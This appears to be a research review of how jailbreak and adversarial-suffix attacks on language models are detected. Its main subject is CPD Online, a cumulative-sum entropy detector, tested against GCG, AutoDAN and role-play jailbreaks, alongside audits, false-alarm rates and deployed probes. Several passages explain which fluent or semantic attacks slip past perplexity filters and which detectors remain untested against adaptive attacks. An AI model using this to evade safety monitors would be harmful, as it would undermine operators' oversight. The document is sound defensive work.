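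On a benchmark where average perplexity doesn't help detect attacks, CPD Online had a higher F1 than the best perplexity window on five of six models and tied on the sixth. But in a test on one model, adding up surprisal worked better than adding up entropy. CPD Online's lead over perplexity windows also disappeared on attack families that weren't used to set the threshold.

### Adding up small deviations

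The method comes from factory quality control, where the statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. A simple control chart tests each measurement separately. It catches large, sudden faults but tends to miss a small fault that persists, because no single measurement is extreme.

In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) gives an example with 20 samples whose true mean rises slightly at the 11th. No sample crosses the usual limit of three standard deviations, but a cumulative sum of the deviations raises an alarm at the 13th.

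A windowed perplexity filter resembles the simple chart because it judges each stretch of a prompt separately. A fluent suffix can stay below the threshold in every window even if the model's uncertainty is slightly higher than usual throughout.

### A baseline from the system prompt

To measure a rise, the detector needs a normal level. It takes this from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user message. The model computes an entropy at each of the $m$ system-prompt tokens, and these supply a typical value and a typical spread:

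$$\hat\mu_0 = \mathrm{median}(H^{\text{sys}}_1,\dots,H^{\text{sys}}_m), \qquad \hat\sigma_0 = 1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_i\,\big|H^{\text{sys}}_i-\hat\mu_0\big|.$$

The second median is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The detector sets a small minimum for $\hat\sigma_0$ to avoid dividing by nearly zero.

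Suppose a short system prompt has entropies of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 nats. The median is 2, and the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 7, with a median of 1, so $\hat\sigma_0$ is 1.48. The ordinary mean and standard deviation would be 3.4 and 2.9, both inflated by the 9.

The detector then expresses each entropy in the user's message in these units:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t-\hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}.$$

In the example, a user token with an entropy of 4 nats has a $Z$ of 1.35. If ordinary messages have about the same entropies as the system prompt, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed, their $Z$ values should fluctuate around 0.

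The same example shows a weakness of this choice. A few of the system prompt's values are much further above the median than the low values are below it, so the system prompt's own $Z$ values average 0.94. When entropies are skewed like this, the sum tends to climb on harmless text too, so the threshold has to be higher. A one-sentence system prompt also provides few values, which makes the baseline unreliable.

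### An alarm at the eighth token

The running sum starts at 0 and changes with every token:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

Here $k$ is a fixed amount subtracted at each step, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues set to 0 in their main tests. The sum resets to 0 whenever it would become negative, so a long stretch of low entropy can't cancel a later rise. The detector raises an alarm at the first token where $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It estimates that the suffix began at the token right after the sum was last 0.

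The table works through eight invented values with $k=0$ and $h=4$.

| Token | $Z$ | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

The alarm comes at token 8, although no single $Z$ exceeds 1.3. The dip at token 6 delays the alarm but doesn't reset the sum. The sum is last zero at token 2, so the estimated onset is token 3. The clear rise starts at token 4, but the estimate includes token 3 because it was slightly above the baseline. Such errors can be larger. In Bourazas's example, the same rule places the change at the 8th sample instead of the 11th.

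Entropy adds a delay of its own, because the suffix can affect the sum only from its second token onward.

Real thresholds are much higher than 4. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's conference poster shows one of 43.9 for Llama 2 7B. Starting from 0, the sum reaches that threshold after 44 tokens if $Z$ averages 1. A 20-token suffix would have to average about 2.2. On that model, GCG suffixes made the sum rise abruptly, while the fluent attacks made it rise slowly and less consistently.

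The calculation takes one addition and one comparison per token. It can also stop a message before the model has finished reading it, whereas Hu and colleagues' token labels can depend on later text.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues say their work is the first, to their knowledge, to apply online change-point detection to the tokens of a single request. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, proposed using a cumulative sum of token perplexities to find injected text, but did not implement it. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a cumulative sum over whole conversations. It gives each turn a risk score, subtracts the average for benign conversations, and adds the result to a running total, which still rises when an attack is spread over many mild messages.

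### A benchmark that average perplexity cannot solve

The benchmark contains 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request followed by an optimized suffix. Of these, 200 come from GCG, 200 from AutoDAN (in this section, always the method of Zhu and colleagues), 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST and 200 from AutoDAN-HGA.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also chose 1,012 benign prompts for each model, half from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a set of varied instructions. They sorted the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts into 70 narrow ranges of average perplexity, then drew benign prompts from those ranges in the same proportions.

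A smaller example with three ranges shows the effect. Suppose 30% of attacks have low perplexity, 50% medium and 20% high, and the benign prompts have the same split. A random attack falls in a higher range than a random benign prompt with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times (0.3+0.5) = 0.31.$$

The attack prompt falls in the higher range in 31% of pairs, the benign prompt does in another 31%, and the two share a range in the remaining 38%. If neither kind tends to score higher within a range, the attack prompt scores higher in half of the pairs that share one, and the AUROC is 0.31 + 0.19 = 0.5.

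The measured values ran from 0.46 to 0.51. They aren't exactly 0.5 partly because the matching excluded GCG and AutoDAN-HGA, which account for 400 of the attacks. The values confirm that the matching worked, but they don't measure how average perplexity would perform on ordinary traffic, where benign prompts aren't preselected to resemble attacks.

Matching also makes the test harder for windowed perplexity, because a window's score tends to rise and fall with the average. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not match the prompts on entropy, so the test was not made harder for CPD Online in the same way.

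### Results on six models

The tests covered two sizes each of Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. Alshaalan and Rodrigues split the prompts into five parts, chose the threshold with the highest F1 on four of them, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. They call the detector training-free because it has no classifier to train, but choosing the threshold this way still requires labeled attacks.

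For comparison, they ran windowed perplexity with windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and reported the best result for each model. Because they chose the window size by test score, the comparison slightly favors windowed perplexity.

| Model | Best window | F1, window | F1, CPD Online | AUROC, window | AUROC, CPD Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
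| Llama 2 13B | 10 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Average perplexity scored an F1 of 0.67 on all six models, the same as flagging every prompt would. CPD Online does clearly better, but its lead over the windowed baseline averages only 0.04 and comes mostly from the Llama models and the larger Qwen.

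CPD Online's F1 also varied across the five parts, with a standard deviation between 0.04 and 0.11. Its lead exceeded the standard deviation only on the two Llama models. All six models scored the same attacks, so six results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they would be from six separate experiments.

### Where the alarms fall

For Llama 2 7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also recorded where in the prompt each detector raised its alarms. The suffix contained 79.6% of CPD Online's alarms, compared with 17% to 46% for windows. Those percentages count every flagged prompt, including benign ones, which have no suffix. The last column below excludes benign prompts.

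| Detector | Benign prompts | Attacks with an alarm before or across the start of the suffix | Attacks with alarms only in the suffix | Share of flagged attacks with alarms only in the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD Online | 20.5% | 0% | 79.6% | 100% |
| 1-token window | 39.3% | 14.5% | 46.3% | 76% |
| 5-token window | 37.4% | 23.1% | 39.5% | 63% |
| 10-token window | 39.9% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 40% |
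| 15-token window | 33.7% | 27.6% | 38.7% | 58% |
| 20-token window | 45.1% | 37.9% | 17.0% | 31% |

So the headline figure reflects both fewer false alarms and better placement. Together, these shares and the F1 scores imply that CPD Online caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of benign prompts, while the 15-token window caught about as many attacks but flagged roughly 42% of benign prompts. CPD Online therefore made about half as many false alarms, but a service that refuses every flagged prompt would still refuse about one in five benign prompts, which is far too many.

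The perfect placement is less impressive because the harmful requests are mostly single sentences. A 15-token request would need an average $Z$ of almost 3 to reach the threshold of 43.9 before the suffix started. Requests of several hundred tokens would give CPD Online more opportunity to raise an alarm too early. Short requests also put long windows at a disadvantage. If the request has fewer than 20 tokens, the first 20-token window always covers the boundary between request and suffix, so it can never count as inside the suffix.

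These results are also for the alarm, which comes some way into the suffix, and not for the estimated onset. To cut out the suffix, an operator would need to know how far the estimated onset tends to be from the true start, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't report. Unlike token labels, the method doesn't estimate where a suffix ends.

### Surprisal works better than entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute their results to sustained shifts in the model's uncertainty. They tested the two parts of this explanation, accumulation and the use of entropy, separately on Llama 2 7B by applying both a running sum and a one-token window to each signal.

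| Method | F1, surprisal | F1, entropy | AUROC, surprisal | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| One-token window | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Replacing the window with a running sum raised F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. Replacing surprisal with entropy lowered F1 slightly with either method. A longer window would not have matched the running sum, because the best window for surprisal, at 15 tokens, reached an F1 of only 0.74. The gain on this model therefore comes from the running sum, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues conclude.

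They still used entropy for the rest of the paper, arguing that the system prompt provides a baseline for entropy but not for surprisal. This is debatable, since a model also assigns a surprisal to every system-prompt token. An operator building such a detector has good reason to try surprisal first. However, the comparison covers only one model, and the ranking could differ on others.

In the earlier forum post that proposed S2, GPT-2's entropy was about the same in GCG suffixes as in the requests. The abrupt rise in entropy that GCG caused on Llama 2 7B may therefore depend on the scoring model or on using the system prompt as the baseline.

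### Longer prompts can collect higher scores

A running sum can also benefit from differences in prompt length. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched benign prompts to attacks on perplexity but not on length, and they report no baseline that uses length alone. The attacks may well be longer, because every attack is a request plus a suffix, while many benign prompts are plain questions.

The next table shows a running sum applied to the surprisals of three invented prompts that each average 4 nats per token. The baseline is 3.5 nats, the spread is 1 and $k$ is 0.

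| Prompt | Average perplexity | Highest running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, all at 4 nats | 55 | 10 |
| 20 tokens, ten at 3 nats and then ten at 5 | 55 | 15 |
| 60 tokens, all at 4 nats | 55 | 30 |

Average perplexity can't distinguish between any of these prompts. The running sum scores the second prompt higher than the first because the second's surprisal rises halfway through, which is the pattern the detector is meant to find. But the third prompt scores highest, even though nothing changes within it, because it is longer and its average surprisal is slightly above the baseline.

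Longer prompts tend to reach a higher sum even without such an excess. If the $Z$ values were independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest value of the sum would grow roughly with the square root of the length, from about 6 in a 25-token prompt to about 12 in a 100-token one.

The usual remedy is a positive $k$. Bourazas explains that subtracting it gives the sum a steady downward pull, so that only a shift larger than $k$ can drive it up for long. The standard choice is half the size of the shift that one wants to detect. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried three values:

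| Model | F1, $k=-0.5$ | F1, $k=0$ | F1, $k=0.5$ | F1, best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The negative setting performed best. It adds half a unit to the sum at every token and is not part of the standard method. In the eight-token example, it would trigger the alarm earlier, at token 5, and move the estimated onset to token 1 because the sum would never return to 0.

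One possible explanation is that the score partly measures length. With $k=-0.5$, text exactly at the baseline collects about 10 points in 20 tokens and 40 points in 80. Another possibility is that the system prompt sets the baseline too high for some models. If the entropy of ordinary messages is usually below the baseline, a negative $k$ only corrects that error. The F1 scores fit both explanations.

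The results at $k=0.5$ are somewhat reassuring, because the downward pull greatly reduces how much score can build up over a long benign prompt, and CPD Online still beat the best window by 0.01 to 0.05 on the Llama and Qwen models. On Vicuna, however, it fell behind by 0.06 and 0.07. Comparing attacks with benign prompts of the same length would show how much of the remaining lead comes from a change within the prompt.

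### Attacks that played no part in setting the threshold

In the main test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold using prompts that included all five families of attack. They also left out one family at a time, set the threshold on the other families and the benign prompts, and tested it on the missing family. They did this with pools of three, four and five families.

| Families in the pool | F1, CPD Online, $k=0$ | F1, CPD Online, $k=-0.5$ | F1, best window |
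|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

At the standard setting, CPD Online lost its advantage over windows and trailed them by 0.01 to 0.02. At $k=-0.5$, it led by about as much. The window results again benefit somewhat from hindsight, since Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked the best length for every combination of model and missing family. A defender facing a new attack would have to choose a length in advance.

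Much of the fall in F1 from the main test's 0.77 to 0.85 comes from the higher proportion of benign prompts. Each of these tests compared one family of 100 to 312 attacks with the benign prompts. A detector that catches 84% of attacks and flags 22% of benign prompts, the rates estimated above for Llama 2 7B, has an F1 of 0.82 on the balanced benchmark. At the same rates, its F1 is 0.57 with 200 attacks and all 1,012 benign prompts, and 0.41 with 100 attacks. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.28 with 200 attacks.

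AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of attacks and benign prompts, and it stayed high. At $k=-0.5$, it averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 for CPD Online and between 0.87 and 0.89 for windowed perplexity. The running sum still ranked most unfamiliar attacks above most benign prompts, but no better than windowed perplexity did. This lack of an advantage is a more serious problem for the method than the drop in F1, because operators usually want a detector to catch attacks that don't exist yet.

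### SPD, and benign text with higher perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared CPD Online with SPD, the reply-based classifier of Candogan and colleagues. On an earlier pool of prompts for Llama 2 7B, CPD Online had an F1 of 0.82 and SPD 0.78, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. On the attack data released with SPD, CPD Online had an F1 of 0.98 and SPD 0.90.

The first difference is small enough to be noise. In the second test, CPD Online used a threshold set on half of the data, while SPD ran as released. Neither comparison used the six-model benchmark, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues present both only as supporting evidence. The results still suggest that prompt entropy can compete with a trained classifier on Llama 2.

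A larger difference appeared when benign text became harder to predict. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept the attacks the same but chose benign prompts to match two or three times the attacks' perplexity, to imitate traffic with more technical or multilingual messages. These are the averages over the six models at $k=0$:

| Target for benign perplexity | F1, CPD Online | F1, best window | AUROC, CPD Online | AUROC, best window |
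|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as attacks | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Twice | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Three times | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

An earlier test, with 724 attacks on Llama 2 7B, gave a starker result. At three times the perplexity, CPD Online caught 84% of attacks and flagged 18% of benign prompts, while the 15-token window flagged 99% of benign prompts. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy's result on F1 tuning predicts such over-flagging when scores carry little information.

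Surprisingly, CPD Online improved as the benign prompts became less predictable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that such prompts keep a steady entropy even when their perplexity is high. Length could also contribute. Alon and Kamfonas found that very high perplexities often belonged to short messages, so selecting for high perplexity may have selected shorter benign prompts, which accumulate lower sums.

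Alshaalan and Rodrigues set new thresholds for each of these conditions, so their results show that a good threshold exists for unusual traffic. But an operator whose traffic changed would keep using the old threshold until somebody recalibrated it.

### A rise on one model can be a fall on another

CPD Online is designed to detect only rises in entropy, and a one-sided sum of this kind is slow to detect falls. In one of Bourazas's examples, a one-sided sum raises a false alarm about once in 200 measurements when nothing has shifted. After a small shift in the direction it isn't designed to detect, it raises an alarm only about once in 970 measurements.

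Whether entropy rises or falls may depend on the model. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied a model's final output step to its intermediate layers to get early predictions, then measured whether the entropy of those predictions tended to rise or fall over the course of harmful and benign prompts. In harmful prompts, it fell on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and rose on Gemma.

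Their results support the general idea of tracking entropy through the prompt. In one comparison on three models, a rank-based measure of the trend had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.83, while the AUROC of average entropy ranged from 0.62 to 0.89. But the prompts were plain harmful requests without optimized suffixes, so the trend probably reflects their subject and phrasing. When Nikolenko and colleagues used benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the AUROC of their measures fell below 0.5.

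The signal was also weaker at the final layer, where CPD Online gets its entropies. The AUROC of the trend fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on Llama 3.1 and from 0.80 to 0.46 on Gemma, though it hardly changed on Qwen3. Before using CPD Online on a new model, an operator would need to check that suffixes raise the model's final-layer entropy.

### What the tests leave open

All six models in the benchmark are open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Boreiko and colleagues found that an attack's trace can depend on the target model, so the results may not carry over to newer models.

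The benchmark also contains only suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave for future work both attacks at the start of a message and instructions hidden in retrieved documents. The text around an attack in a document could be long and varied, which would test both the baseline and the resets.

The cumulative sum is the fastest possible detector of a known shift if measurements are independent and the sum uses likelihood ratios. This guarantee doesn't cover CPD Online, because token entropies depend on one another and the sum uses entropy instead, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe as a heuristic substitute. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring measurements shortens the average wait for a false alarm from 200 measurements to 38. Thresholds for CPD Online therefore have to be set using real benign traffic, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false positive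 rates across languages and subjects. They also advise pairing the detector with a safety classifier, since the detector can select which prompts the classifier checks.

No attack in the benchmark targeted the running sum, so CPD Online has not faced an adaptive test like the one that defeated FJD.

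## 2026: jailbreaks without unusual tokens, and false alarms on ordinary traffic

A deployed token-level detector will also receive jailbreaks that no optimizer wrote, and far more benign prompts than attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit, found that a perplexity filter flagged none of 100 jailbreaks written in ordinary language. At a realistic attack rate, most alarms from CPD Online, the entropy detector published in May, would be false.

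One reply is that such a detector should only choose which prompts get a closer check, and something else should do the blocking. In one test of this, CPD Online cut calls to a safety classifier by up to 42% while missing slightly more attacks. But all the attacks in the test were optimized suffixes, so it doesn't show how well this setup would catch jailbreaks in ordinary language.

### A hundred jailbreaks in ordinary language

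The audit covers six defenses that people can put in front of a model on their own machine, where no company moderates the traffic. The researchers call a jailbreak semantic if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text and the attack isn't concentrated in a short run of tokens. They took 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and from a set they designed themselves. The prompts average about 400 tokens, and many use role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios.

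They sent the prompts to six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's safety classifier, classified the reply as meaningfully complying with the harmful request. Three people checked a subset of these classifications and settled disagreements by majority vote.

The perplexity filter used a sliding window of 10 tokens and five thresholds. With 100 prompts and six models, that gives 3,000 records.

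| Model | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |

The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks. Each prompt appears 30 times, so the 346 include repeats. Granite accounts for 260 of them.

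The differences between the columns are weak evidence about the filter. Passing or blocking a prompt can't make a model more likely to comply, so the increase on Gemma must come from variation in the replies or in the judging. The decrease on Phi-4 may have the same cause.

The paper attributes another 803 records (27%) to a "token-ratio heuristic", which reportedly filtered them even though no signal exceeded the threshold. It lists ratios of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 but doesn't define what the ratio compares. These settings would fit a rule that flags a prompt when one short window scores several times higher than a baseline, but such a rule should pass a record with no score above the threshold. Even if the heuristic did block all 803 records, the audit didn't test it on benign prompts, so it might block a quarter of those too.

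### A detector outside its intended range

The researchers call the result a "deployment failure rather than a design failure", because the filter suits the high-perplexity attacks it was built for. This reading is fair, since Alon and Kamfonas had already reported in 2023 that their classifier missed human-written jailbreaks. The audit's prompts had perplexities at or below the benign range, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most benign traffic.

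The audit counts a prompt as a semantic jailbreak only if its perplexity is ordinary, so the zero is less informative than it looks. The thresholds were probably also lenient. The windowed filter of Jain and colleagues flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, and a filter that strict would probably have flagged a few of these 100 prompts by accident.

The audit shows that publicly available prompts of this kind still work on some 2026 models. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense. Four models refused every prompt even without a defense, while the best of the five single-turn defenses lowered the average success rate only from 13.3% to 10.7%.

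The sixth defense used a cumulative sum, as CPD Online does, but added up a harmfulness score for each turn of a conversation. The attacks split a harmful request into polite steps. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of those and 15% of the others, so conversations with an alarm were slightly less likely to end in a jailbreak. The scores didn't tend to rise during these attacks, as they must for a cumulative sum to help.

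The audit did not test detectors that use entropy or the first tokens of the reply. Free Jailbreak Detection, which uses the reply, had an AUROC of at least 0.80 on human-written jailbreaks, so the audit's result doesn't extend to every detector built on token probabilities. The work of Nikolenko and colleagues on entropy trends doesn't settle the question for entropy, because they did not check whether their harmful prompts succeeded as jailbreaks and they present the trends as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. The audit's attackers also did not try to adapt to any defense.

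### Harmful conversations in real logs

Collections of jailbreaks may not represent what people send to chatbots. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed about 104,000 of the 2.2 million conversations they gathered. They measured, among other things, the mean surprisal of users' messages under a small open model and tokens per byte, roughly the inverse of the characters-per-token measure in CPT-Filtering.

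Neither measure differed by more than a negligible amount between jailbreaks and normal conversations. The researchers measured differences with Cliff's delta ($\delta$), the chance that a random jailbreak scores higher than a random normal conversation minus the chance that it scores lower. This converts directly to the measure used for detectors:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1+\delta}{2}.$$

The paper treats a delta below 0.15 as negligible, which corresponds to an AUROC below 0.575. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20, or an AUROC of only 0.60.

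The labels limit what this shows. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if a classifier rated the user's side as toxic, whatever method the user tried. This definition includes crude messages that contain no jailbreak and leaves out polite jailbreaks. About 5% of the conversations met it.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

If a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, and a detector catches a share $r$ of the attacks and flags a share $f$ of benign prompts, then the share of its alarms that are right is

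$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that CPD Online caught 83% to 84% of attacks and flagged 18% to 29% of benign prompts in the smaller of their two benchmarks for Llama 2 7B. The next table applies the formula to these rates, with attacks making up 4.2% of traffic.

| Benign perplexity relative to attacks | Detector | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged | Alarms that are right |
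|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | CPD Online | 84% | 29% | 11% |
| Same | 15-token window | 82% | 37% | 9% |
| Twice | CPD Online | 83% | 20% | 15% |
| Twice | 15-token window | 80% | 49% | 7% |
| Three times | CPD Online | 84% | 18% | 17% |
| Three times | 15-token window | 100% | 99% | 4% |

In 10,000 prompts, CPD Online would catch about 353 of the 420 attacks and flag between 1,724 and 2,778 benign prompts. That is about five to eight false alarms for each attack caught. The last window in the table does no better than picking prompts at random.

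The true figures could be much worse, because 4.2% is an estimate of how often people send toxic or unsafe messages, not optimized suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues base it on *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. One of that study's two classifiers labeled 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual. Many of the jailbreaks in the logs were exact copies of prompts circulating online, which an operator could catch by matching the text. If optimized suffixes made up 1% of traffic, only 3% to 5% of CPD Online's alarms would be correct. If they made up 0.1%, at most 0.5% would be.

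If 4.2% of prompts are attacks, a detector that catches 84% of them can flag at most 3.7% of benign prompts for at least half of its alarms to be right. Even that rate might be too high for a filter that blocks prompts. *PromptShield* (2025), a study of detectors for injected instructions, questions whether any provider would want to block 3% of harmless use. CPD Online's false-alarm rates are six to ten times as high. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more attacks.

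Detectors trained on examples of attacks have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. Its precision was 11.7% when the benign cases were all ordinary but 3.9% when they were all chosen to be difficult, so a precision figure means little without a description of the benign cases.

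### Whose messages get flagged

False alarms affect some users more than others. Perplexity filters are most likely to flag code and non-English text, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues add technical documentation and specialist jargon.

An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a detector flags 60% of benign prompts in one language and 16% of the rest. If that language makes up 5% of benign prompts, the overall false positive rate is only about 18%.

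For CPD Online, it is less clear which users would get the most false alarms. The detector flagged fewer benign prompts when their perplexity was higher, so the pattern for perplexity filters may not apply. The paper gives no breakdown by language or subject. The test behind the 18% to 29% range also left out Swahili and Finnish because of their extreme tokenization, so those rates exclude some of the text most likely to cause false alarms.

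Classifiers that judge meaning flag different benign prompts than token statistics do. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a prompt-injection classifier that had an F1 above 0.98 on data like its training data but flagged about a third of a set of benign, security-related prompts from public collections. In *BELLS-O* (2026), every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than 25% of benign requests written in the style of a jailbreak. One caught 95.3% of attacks but flagged 81.9of those benign requests. Both tests use deliberately difficult prompts, so these rates are not estimates for everyday traffic. The results still show that replacing token statistics with a classifier can move false alarms from programmers and speakers of other languages to people who write role-play or ask about security.

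### Sending flagged prompts to a second check

A false alarm does much less harm if it only triggers a second check. Jain and colleagues suggested using perplexity filters this way in 2023, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the idea by using CPD Online to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard. LLaMA Guard took about half a second per prompt on a data-center GPU, while CPD Online adds almost no delay.

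Of the 17,297 prompts in the test stream, 724 were suffix attacks. The benign prompts were chosen to have three times the attacks' perplexity. LLaMA Guard checked only the prompts that scored above a threshold, and the rest were treated as benign.

| Classifier | Gate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 | None | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0% |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | 5-token window | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
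| LLaMA Guard 1 | CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | None | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | 10-token window | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |

With the first version of LLaMA Guard, CPD Online avoided 7,301 calls, which cut about 67 minutes from the two hours and 39 minutes of classifier time. Average perplexity avoided only eight calls. Skipping 42% of prompts at random would have cut recall to about 0.49, so CPD Online's scores helped choose which prompts to skip.

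The savings depend on how one picks the threshold. At the threshold with the highest F1, CPD Online saved 22.3% of calls to the first version and 16.7% to the second. The larger figures come from the threshold that saved the most calls while F1 still equaled its highest value when rounded to two decimals.

F1 also doesn't show the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Judging from the rounded figures, gating the first version missed roughly 20 attacks that the classifier alone would have caught, but removed about 45 false alarms. An operator who considers a missed attack much worse than a false alarm would consider the gated version worse, even if F1 is unchanged.

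An attack that the gate misses never reaches the classifier, so the combined system can't catch more attacks than the gate flags. To miss few attacks, the gate has to flag many benign prompts too. It skipped only 7,301 prompts, so it must have sent at least 56% of the benign ones to LLaMA Guard. The stricter threshold in the earlier table, which flagged 18% of benign prompts, would avoid about 79% of classifier calls, but 16% of attacks would bypass the classifier.

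The stream contained no semantic jailbreaks, which are a bigger concern. A classifier that evaluates meaning is the part of the system most likely to recognize them, but only if the gate forwards them. If CPD Online scored them like the benign prompts in this test, about four in ten would never reach LLaMA Guard. A gate based on the audit's perplexity filter would have withheld all 100 of the audit's prompts from the classifier.

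### Evidence from deployed systems

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results from live traffic for a jailbreak detector based on surprisal or entropy. The audit used 2026 models but tested only perplexity, and CPD Online's published tests include no models newer than 2024.

NVIDIA ships perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails, but its published detection rates come from an assembled dataset. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a setup guide, offers the checks as a cheaper alternative to asking a language model about every prompt. Using them instead avoids the cost of the language model call but loses the model's judgment of what the prompt means. If the server running the checks fails, they let every request through without telling the user, so NVIDIA advises operators to monitor the server.

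The closest evidence for routing comes from systems that use a different signal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage safeguard at the AI company Anthropic, meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. It monitors the exchange as the model writes its reply and sends suspicious cases to a larger classifier.

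In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. This supports the case for routing, since a first stage can escalate many harmless exchanges without many users noticing. But the probe escalated a far smaller share of traffic than CPD Online did in the LLaMA Guard test, and it was trained on labeled examples of harmful exchanges.

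Google DeepMind uses similar probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system uses the probe's classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the inputs in between to a language model. This method used the language model on less than 10% of inputs and missed fewer attacks than using it on all of them.

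Probes that average evidence over a whole prompt had the same dilution problem as average perplexity. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts by using the highest-scoring tokens instead. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but the team reports that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.
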